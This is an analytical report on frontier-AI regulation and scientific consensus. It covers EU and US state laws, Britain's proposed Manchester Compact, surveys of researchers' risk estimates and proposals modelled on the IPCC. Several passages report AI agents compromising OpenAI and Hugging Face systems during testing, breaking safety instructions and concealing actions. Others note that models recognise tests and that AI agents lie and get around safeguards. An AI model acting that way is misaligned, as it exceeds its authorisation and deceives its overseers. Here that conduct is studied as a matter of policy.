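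In September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked the president to publish the framework for the government's voluntary reviews of frontier models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or what happens if they find something alarming.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has no general AI law. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee on human rights called for one, with duties proportionate to each system's risks. The government's reply in November emphasised the role of existing regulators. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers had been struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

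On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four commitments countries would make: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to it at a summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency.

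When asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit because AI is advancing quickly, but gave no timetable for a bill.

A day earlier, the heads of AISI, the government's testing institute, had sent him a letter. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always behaves as its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Here a government body states the third step of the argument for requiring proof before release. The government responded by asking companies to be open and offering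 them help with testing, but it did not ask them to hold back any releases.

Seeking international agreement first makes some sense for Britain, because most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, and a rule that applied only in Britain might just delay British users' access to them. But the EU and three American states have passed laws without waiting for other governments, and companies have changed what they publish as a result. Britain could pass similar disclosure rules now and still negotiate the compact.

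### Where "risk-based" stops short of proportion

Legislators call many of these laws risk-based, and the laws place heavier duties on some AI than on other AI, but above a certain point the duties stop increasing. In the EU, a program that sorts job applications and one that helps run a power grid have to meet the same general standard of acceptable risk. In the three American states, a large developer has the same duties whether its model could kill 51 people or everyone on Earth. Under the rule, the limit on the probability of killing everyone would be about 160 million times stricter than the limit for killing 51 people.

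Legislators had reasons for stopping there. The EU wanted to encourage AI use as well as protect people, and later delayed its rules to avoid costs it considered unjustified. Newsom wanted more evidence before imposing limits, and Pritzker presented SB 315 as supporting "responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). A strict numerical limit would also have banned products that hundreds of millions of people already use, because no developer can yet show that a frontier model meets one.

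That is a good reason not to apply the strictest limit to every current model. It doesn't explain why none of these governments has set even a loose limit that developers could try to meet for the worst harms. Disclosure and audits may produce the evidence needed to set one, but for now the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

| Regime | Must safety be shown before release? | Is there a stated limit? | Does an outsider check? | Can an authority refuse or withdraw permission? |
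|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, but usually to the developer's own satisfaction | No number; remaining risk must be "acceptable" | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | Cannot refuse most systems; can withdraw them |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer must assess risks; under the voluntary code, it must find them acceptable | Set by the developer under the code | Usually, under the code; the Commission can also evaluate models | No prior approval; the Commission can request withdrawal |
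| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer would have had to assess risks and take reasonable care | No number; no "unreasonable" risk | Yearly audits | No prior approval; a court could have stopped a release |
| California, SB 53 | No; developer publishes its assessment | Set by the developer | No | No; fines only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No; developer publishes its assessment | Set by the developer | No | No; fines only |
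| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from January 2028) | No; developer publishes its assessment | Set by the developer | Yearly audits of compliance | No; fines only |
| White House accord | No | None announced | Auditors hired by the companies | No; voluntary |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not proposed | Not proposed | Independent experts | Not proposed |

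## What AI scientists agree on

A government that wanted to set its own limit on the risk from frontier AI would probably ask AI scientists for advice. It could ask how capable AI will become, how likely a catastrophe is, whether present methods can assure safety, or what governments should do. Scientists can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. A researcher might expect AI to surpass people within ten years, put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, believe that nobody can show it is that low, and still oppose licensing because she thinks it would protect large companies from competition.

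### How capable AI will become

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. Invitations reached 18,459 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before, and 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. The invitation offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Most questions went to a random subset of participants, often in more than one wording, so the survey also measured how much the wording affected the answers.

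AI researchers' forecasts depend greatly on how the question is asked. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their forecast was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The format of the answer also had an effect. Researchers who named the year when the first milestone would have a 50 per cent chance of being reached put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for several fixed dates implied that it was 34 years away.

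Opinion also changes quickly. A similar survey in 2022 had put the first milestone at 2060. Some of the 2023 forecasts have already proved far too slow. Researchers thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those, and the machine-checked work on its generalised form that Kelly and colleagues cite came about three years after that forecast.

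The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 experts from 37 countries, appointed by the UN General Assembly. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel found that AI progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. The best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

Researchers agree less about where this progress will lead. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. Seventy-six per cent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities. Developers have since changed their methods as well as scaling up, so the survey is a poor guide to what the respondents expect now.

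### How likely a catastrophe is

Grace and colleagues asked about the worst outcomes in four ways:

| What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI able to outdo people at every task has an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
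| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be a more likely cause than AI advances as a whole. Yet the median estimate from researchers asked about loss of control was twice as high as the median for AI advances in general. Adding a 100-year limit to the question made little difference, which suggests that many respondents either expected any disaster within a century or paid little attention to the wording. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison.

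Answers also varied widely around the medians. On the broadest question, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, and one in ten put it at 25 per cent or more, while 42 per cent put it below 5 per cent. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of something extremely bad.

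The low response rate leaves some doubt about how typical these views are. The 38 per cent are about 1,000 people, or 6 per cent of everyone the invitation reached. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that people with particular opinions had been more likely to respond, and found none that would change the results much. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that serious concern was common among AI researchers in 2023, but weak evidence that the true probability is near 5 per cent, because these researchers are not trained forecasters and their answers depend so much on the question. However, of 671 respondents, 55 per cent thought that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

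*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller and newer survey, covered 111 AI experts and looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. It found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, but worried people also have more reason to learn about them, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

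Signed statements avoid the problems of numerical estimates because they don't include any. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, also signed.

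Yann LeCun, who shared that award with them and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. He argued that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks because it did not exist, and that it was premature to discuss making it safe before anyone had a design for AI as capable as a dog. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main deep learning team, did not sign either. He was more worried about pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and wanted AI to advance faster because he thought it would help with all of them. Other researchers, such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, had objected to that spring's open letter calling for a pause because they thought it distracted from harms AI was already causing.

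The statement shows that many eminent scientists took extinction seriously, even though LeCun and Ng refused to sign it. But someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 1 in 2. Its wording also appealed to people with no technical knowledge. In a poll that July, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it.

### Whether present methods can assure safety

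No large survey seems to have asked AI researchers directly whether the safety of AI systems can be assured. The closest question, in a 2023 survey, was whether users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20 per cent of 912 respondents thought this more likely than not. The result shows doubt about one important route to assurance, but not about all of them, because a simple guard does not depend on knowing a system's reasons.

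The best evidence comes from two assessment reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was chaired by Bengio and guided by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report states that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", partly because models more often recognise tests. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says many safeguards are improving but calls current risk management techniques "fallible". Taken alone, that is a modest criticism, since aircraft engineers' methods are fallible too.

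The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more direct in July, writing in its preliminary report: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." The panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and said that keeping them controllable as their abilities grow is an unsolved problem. It also wrote that without independent testing of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

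The panel's members describe their report as a "broad consensus", which does not commit each of them to every sentence. In May, the Millennium Project (2026), a group that studies the future, published comments by Bengio, a co-chair of the panel. He wrote that members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and that some resisted including more hypothetical dangers. He expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. But the published version discusses loss of control, and finds that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. The members may have changed their minds, or they may have found wording that the doubters could accept.

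The co-chairs made stronger statements of their own when the report came out. Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The members had written separately that AI agents might violate instructions and that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and Bengio combined these points into a single claim about catastrophe. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks "too high", which is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate, not a scientific finding.

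Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without a person directing each step. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published that September. According to the brief's official summary, the panel inferred that greater ability can help an AI system with the wrong goals to find loopholes and conceal what it does, and that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they will be able to control more capable ones.

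*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two explanations for the incident. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. Better security would address the first, but to rule out the second, a developer would need a way to check an agent's goals.

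The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it also refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes a passage in which the panel accepts that experts disagree about extinction, with some considering it plausible and others dismissing it as highly unlikely. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson think the brief treats a company's failings as a technical problem. The brief contains no recommendations. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, called in the press release for new safeguards to provide "system-level assurance", but this was Lu's own view.

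### What governments should do

The strongest claim of agreement on policy concerns *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, as well as legal scholars, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died that March. In the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, Russell called the paper "a consensus paper by leading experts" and said it called for strict government regulation instead of voluntary codes.

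Besides the licensing powers described earlier, the authors wanted to require developers to demonstrate that their systems could not cause harm. They also proposed strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed. These proposals come close to requiring proof in proportion to harm, and the authors have unusually strong credentials. But the author list shows only that these 25 people agreed with each other, since anyone who objected to the proposals would not have joined. The authors themselves acknowledged "a lack of consensus about how to manage" extreme risks from AI in the abstract, which one of them posted on a research forum as JanB.

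Surveys confirm that lack of consensus. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower speed, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. They agreed much more about safety research, which 70 per cent of 1,329 respondents wanted society to give a higher priority. Research is much easier to support than a restriction because it need not delay anyone's product.

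In the AAAI survey, 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting research towards human-level AI until full safety and control mechanisms existed, which is the most relevant result for a rule of "no development without proof". However, 77 per cent thought it more important to design AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue human-level AI directly. The question was about halting research, so some respondents might still want companies to prove that a product is safe before selling it. Neither survey included a question about that milder rule.

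Some scientists oppose such regulation. Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, and that burdensome licensing would crush innovation. He could be right about the companies' motives even if the danger is real. His objection also shows that disagreement about policy is partly about economics and trust in regulators, which expertise in machine learning does not settle.

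The assessment reports cannot settle the policy question. The UN panel has a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it, and it lists options from binding laws to voluntary commitments. It also found little evidence about how well existing rules work in practice, so even scientists who agreed completely about the danger would have little basis for agreeing on the remedy.

### Where agreement is strongest

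The point scientists agree on most is that no present method can guarantee the behaviour of advanced AI. The UN panel accepted such a claim even though its members come from countries with very different interests, including the United States, China and Russia, and many of the members care more about other problems. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote much the same to the prime minister in November. LeCun's 2023 objection is compatible with this claim, because he argued that it was too early to design safety methods for superhuman AI and did not claim that anyone had them.

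The evidence for this agreement is good but less extensive than the number of documents suggests. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, co-wrote the Science paper, chaired the international report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's sentence about developer goodwill cites the international report, so the two are not independent findings. Surveying a random sample of AI researchers about what current methods can show, and how confidently, would provide better evidence than another committee report.

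The claim scientists agree on is also weaker than the one the argument for restricting AI requires. Regulators approve airliners without a guarantee that they will never crash, and how strong the evidence about AI needs to be depends on how severe the harm could be. A scientist who thinks AI cannot cause a catastrophe may accept that there are no guarantees and still consider today's tests sufficient. Agreement about assurance could therefore support the argument's third step only if scientists agreed more closely about the danger.

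## Whether regulation can rest on a scientific consensus

Regulation may not require scientists to agree about the danger. If developers carry the burden of proof, a government can restrict a system because nobody can show that its risk is acceptably low. Scientists can agree on that while disagreeing about how likely a disaster is. Bengio made this case in 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He accepted that experts give different probabilities, but called it a "simple and indisputable fact" that nobody knew how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. He wrote that people who told him not to worry could not offer a method for demonstrably controlling even the general-purpose systems that existed then.

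Even a sceptic's estimate of the risk may be too high to satisfy the rule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes a ban on superintelligence, put the chance of doom at 0.01 per cent in a podcast debate, Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He later said he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Even so, 0.01 per cent over a century is one in a million a year, which is thousands of times the strict limit for extinction.

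### From a finding to a policy

Scientists who advise on AI can report that no method shows the risk to be below one in a million a year, but they have no special authority on whether one in a million is the right limit, or how many new medicines it would be worth giving up to stay below it. Similarly, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation kills one person in fifty, but that does not settle whether to have it. Someone with a failing heart may decide differently from someone with a sore knee. Unlike the patient, most people exposed to the risk from AI never get the chance to refuse it.

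Bengio moves from the finding to a policy by arguing that rational decision-making under uncertainty leads to the precautionary principle. That holds only for people who already care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about gaining the benefits. Many people do, and they may be right, but this priority is a moral view, and a campaigner who says "scientists agree that AI must be restricted" is presenting it as a scientific result.

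Supporters of the rule can reply that society made this judgement long ago. Governments already demand evidence that aircraft, reactors and medicines are safe, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* points out that safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute and Ball's opponent in the debate, called exempting AI from requirements that other industries have to meet "corporate welfare".

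This is a good argument from consistency. A legislator who accepts the rule for airliners should either apply it to AI or name a relevant difference. But the other industries supply only the form of the rule, because they don't agree on how much risk is acceptable. Drug regulators approve medicines after trials too small to rule out a side effect in one patient in 2,000, while aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

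Ball described the usual American sequence, in which companies build a technology, courts deal with the harm it does, and governments turn the lessons into standards. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for fire and cars, but said that some technologies are too powerful for people to learn from their mistakes. For example, people aren't allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb and pay damages afterwards. Whether AI should be regulated like cars or like hydrogen bombs depends on how much harm it could do, and scientists disagree about that.

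Ball also objected that regulators ask manufacturers for positive claims about parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, and never for proof that a plane won't crash, because nobody can prove a negative. Tegmark replied that the government cares about the overall risk, and that a reactor company must show a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before it can build. Ball's description is closer to American nuclear practice, where that number is only a goal and licences depend on detailed rules. Nobody knows which parts of an AI model to write such rules for, so AI regulators would have to rely much more on the overall number, which is harder to show.

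### How a field comes to agree

Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher at Stanford, has made the most developed proposal for producing a consensus on AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence that has accumulated over time. He counts evidence as rigorous if its methods are transparent and sound and others can repeat them. Writing before the UN set up its panel, he found that AI researchers were producing plenty of evidence and the international report chaired by Bengio was collecting it well, but no institution had the job of getting the field to agree.

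Bommasani calls a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily take part. A consensus is credible if it comes from a legitimate process, rests on evidence and reflects what experts think without outside coercion. Eminent people signed the 2023 statement on extinction and the *Science* paper by 25 authors, but both fall short as consensus by these tests because the statement came with no evidence and the paper represented only its authors' views.

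He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on the job. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. The conference could appoint a working group that meets all year, invite papers that try to settle disputes, and hold debates, with a survey before and after each one to see whether discussion had changed anyone's mind.

Bommasani, a leading advocate of scientific consensus on AI policy, suggests seeking it first on questions that depend mainly on expertise. EU law, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which methods those are. They also disagree about whether computing power is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Bommasani deliberately leaves out whether it is good to regulate AI now, which he thinks depends on broader ideological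 views.

Independence from industry is the weakest part of the plan. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, and most of the computer science academics in one study had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. The paper also criticises an earlier article on evidence-based policy, led by Bommasani, for not disclosing the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage the problem much as it handles conflicts of interest among peer reviewers, but this problem is harder because a conference can easily find another reviewer for one paper but can't replace most of a field.

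### The climate panel's method

Bommasani takes his model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. Under the procedure in IPCC (2013), governments and approved organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau picks authors with a range of views, regions and experience. The authors divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and how to adapt to them, and how to limit it.

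Each group writes a draft, sends it to outside experts, revises it, and sends the new version to governments as well as experts. Each chapter's review editors, who are not allowed to be among its authors, help ensure that it is balanced and complete. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see how the authors handled an objection.

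The authors seek agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they remain unsure, they use standard terms with fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from zero to 1 per cent. An AI panel would need finer terms, because a 1 in 200 risk of extinction and a 1 in 200 million risk would get the same label.

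Authors must also describe opposing views that have significant scientific support. Governments may formally record their dissent from a summary, but *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) reports that they rarely do.

Government officials go through each summary for policymakers line by line in a meeting with the scientists, who can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary without negotiating each line. According to IPCC (2024), accepting them means agreeing that the material is comprehensive, objective and balanced. Once governments approve a summary, they are not supposed to reopen its findings in climate negotiations.

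The IPCC's rules require its summaries to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Its scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause and what effects that warming will have, but governments made the decision in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C. An AI panel could divide the work similarly. Governments would set a limit for a given harm, and scientists would report whether any available method can show that a system stays within it. The resulting law would rest on a scientific consensus about the evidence and a political decision about the limit, and voters would know who was responsible for each.

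Seeking consensus tends to leave out the extremes of a range, because experts find it easiest to agree on the middle. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range left out a possible acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which scientists could not yet model well. De Pryck and Hulme recount that the climate scientist James Hansen blamed "scientific reticence", and that Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues thought governments needed a full account of the uncertainty more than a consensus. This weakness matters more for AI than for climate, because a similar omission in an AI report could remove the harms that the argument for restriction is mainly about.

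The UN's AI panel follows only part of this procedure. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel reports every year, while an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The panel can also issue short briefs between reports, which get less scientific checking. Richer countries insisted on keeping governments out of its work, which protects the scientists from political pressure and makes them faster. But because no government has agreed to the panel's wording, any government can ignore it. The panel is less protected from industry, since four of its 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company.

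### Consensus as a condition of release

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it.

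Industries that resist regulation have often asked for a consensus that their product is dangerous before anyone acts. The statement reverses this, so that disagreement among scientists keeps the product off the market:

| What scientists conclude | If regulators need a consensus on danger | If developers need a consensus on safety |
|---|---|---|
| They agree that it is dangerous | Restricted | Restricted |
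| They disagree | Allowed | Restricted |
| They agree that it is safe | Allowed | Allowed |

The two rules differ only in the middle row, which is where AI is now. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the purpose fairly, but the proposal's text does ask for a prohibition, and nobody can currently meet the condition for lifting it.

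The demand for public support makes the statement more honest than most appeals to science, because scientists would judge whether the technology is safe and the public would decide whether it wants it. In a poll that Hardin cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought the development of superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The campaign is less careful in its publicity. Hardin writes of a "growing global consensus" and quotes Tegmark as saying that "experts want to ban it". The signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell, but also Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, which is evidence of wide support but little evidence of what AI researchers as a group believe. In the AAAI survey published seven months before the statement, most respondents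 opposed halting research towards human-level AI until full safety mechanisms existed.

### Who would certify it, and who could block it

The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists. In the debate, Tegmark proposed independent experts with no money at stake, as with medicines. The company would present measurements of the harms and benefits, and the experts would decide whether the product was good for the public overall. That would work as a procedure, but a committee's approval is not a consensus of the whole field, and the experts would have to make the value judgement as well as the scientific one. Tegmark also said that the law wouldn't need to define superintelligence, because it could list the harms that a developer must rule out. Ball said that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban.

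Even a well-chosen committee may not agree. De Pryck and Hulme cite a 2018 experiment in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

If the committee had to be unanimous, a few dissenters could block a safe system for ever. Suppose a system is safe, but each of 40 experts independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 45 per cent, so the committee would reject the system more often than not. If 36 votes were enough, it would reject the system only about once in a thousand times. Opponents of climate policy have long exploited the unanimity standard by pointing to a handful of dissenting scientists, and opponents of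 AI could do the same under the statement. The word "broad" suggests that unanimity isn't intended, but the statement sets no threshold.

A majority can also be wrong about safety. The night before *Challenger* exploded, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. A committee should therefore consider the reasons for an objection as well as the number of objectors. It could require a dissenter to name a specific way the system might fail that the evidence does not rule out, and require the developer to answer. One person could then block approval with a good argument, but not with a general feeling of unease.

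Ball's deeper worry is how anyone would get the evidence. He argues that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system to study it, so a ban would need an exception, and whoever received the exception would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He wrote that the words about proving superintelligence safe concerned him, and that he would have stayed silent if the statement had called for never building it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, quotes this exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He replies that people can oppose a rush to superintelligence before they have a detailed plan, and that nobody can prove such a system safe, only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark compared the proposed ban to one on child labour, which people rightly wanted before anyone had legally defined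 "child" or "labour". These are fair defences of a petition, but a law would still have to specify who may do the research and who supervises them.

### Disagreement as a warning

One objection to such regulation is that AI safety is too young a field to have a consensus. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that the field is young and calls this alarming. It argues that immaturity is reassuring in most fields, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. AI developers don't need that kind of understanding, since they train their systems without knowing how they work inside. It also argues that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have called global thermonuclear war a serious danger, whereas the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep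 learning are split two to one on the danger from AI.

The split among scientists is good evidence that they don't understand advanced AI well, which supports the claim that nobody can assure it. It is not evidence that AI is dangerous, and the authors say that disagreement alone doesn't establish their thesis. If disagreement counts as a warning, as agreement on danger obviously does, then only agreement on safety could be reassuring. Someone who puts the burden of proof on developers will accept that, but others will see no reason to.

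Bommasani is more hopeful. He writes that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first and agreed only after years of work. People can agree on how to measure a risk even when they disagree about its size.

### Lower standards of evidence

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, compares science on her blog Planned Obsolescence to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and she reckons scientists took about another 80 years to reach a consensus. Cotra takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but she has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on guesses about it. If governments stop waiting for science and act on speculative arguments, she expects bans on vaccines sooner than thoughtful rules for AI.

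The rule examined here is open to the same abuse, because an opponent of vaccines can also say that nobody has proved them safe. Its supporters can answer that a vaccine's side effects harm people one at a time, that trials and monitoring can show serious ones are rare, and that going without vaccines kills people. But this answer works only if those who claim that a product could do extreme harm must give good reasons. Otherwise a campaigner could suggest that a vaccine might sterilise everybody, and demand proof that the chance is below one in a billion. Governments therefore can't rely only on scientists' agreement that safety can't be guaranteed, and must also assess how severe the harm could be.

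Cotra also thinks the slow standards of science could get people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 a randomised trial by the research group METR found that AI tools made some programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test newer tools, the experiment failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. Still, she thinks scientists could agree in time to support serious technical standards. Each new model gives them more to test, and they have already seen AI agents lie, cheat and get around safeguards.

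### Whether fear of catastrophe helps the industry

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects that companies benefit from talk of disaster. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, he recalls that tobacco executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians will pay less attention to discrimination and deepfakes, and will believe that only the companies can control what they have built. Some executives called for a pause in March 2023, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the companies' voluntary rules.

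Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings were convenient, but not that they were false or that the companies planned the effect. The theory also does not easily explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which was aimed at the very catastrophes that executives had warned about. Vague alarm may suit a company, but having to prove its product safe would cost it a great deal of money. A politician who hears an executive warn of extinction can therefore ask which binding rule the company would accept.

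Bengio rejects the complaint that discussing future harms from AI distracts from present ones. He writes that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change because it might distract from child labour, and that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want public oversight of AI. He may underestimate the competition for attention, since legislators have limited time, but the two groups often need the same things, such as incident reports and outside testing.

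### Who the UN panel leaves out

Some critics accept that the UN panel is independent but still think it has made political choices. Its first brief examined how OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during tests. Tucker and colleagues argue that the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do. They say harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving the agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few limits. They object that the brief treats the behaviour as an unexplained property of the model that calls for more technical research. In their view, making companies liable would give governments enough reason to act without relying on a contested claim about catastrophe.

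*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) finds the same tendency in the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The panel's 2026 definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", and doesn't mention objectives or designers.

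The panel did give companies some attention. Both critiques quote passages in which it blames design and deployment decisions or "deliberate corporate choices", and the brief discusses liability, including losses too large for one company to pay. A company's carelessness also does not make its product easier to assure. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators had to examine both the software and the company.

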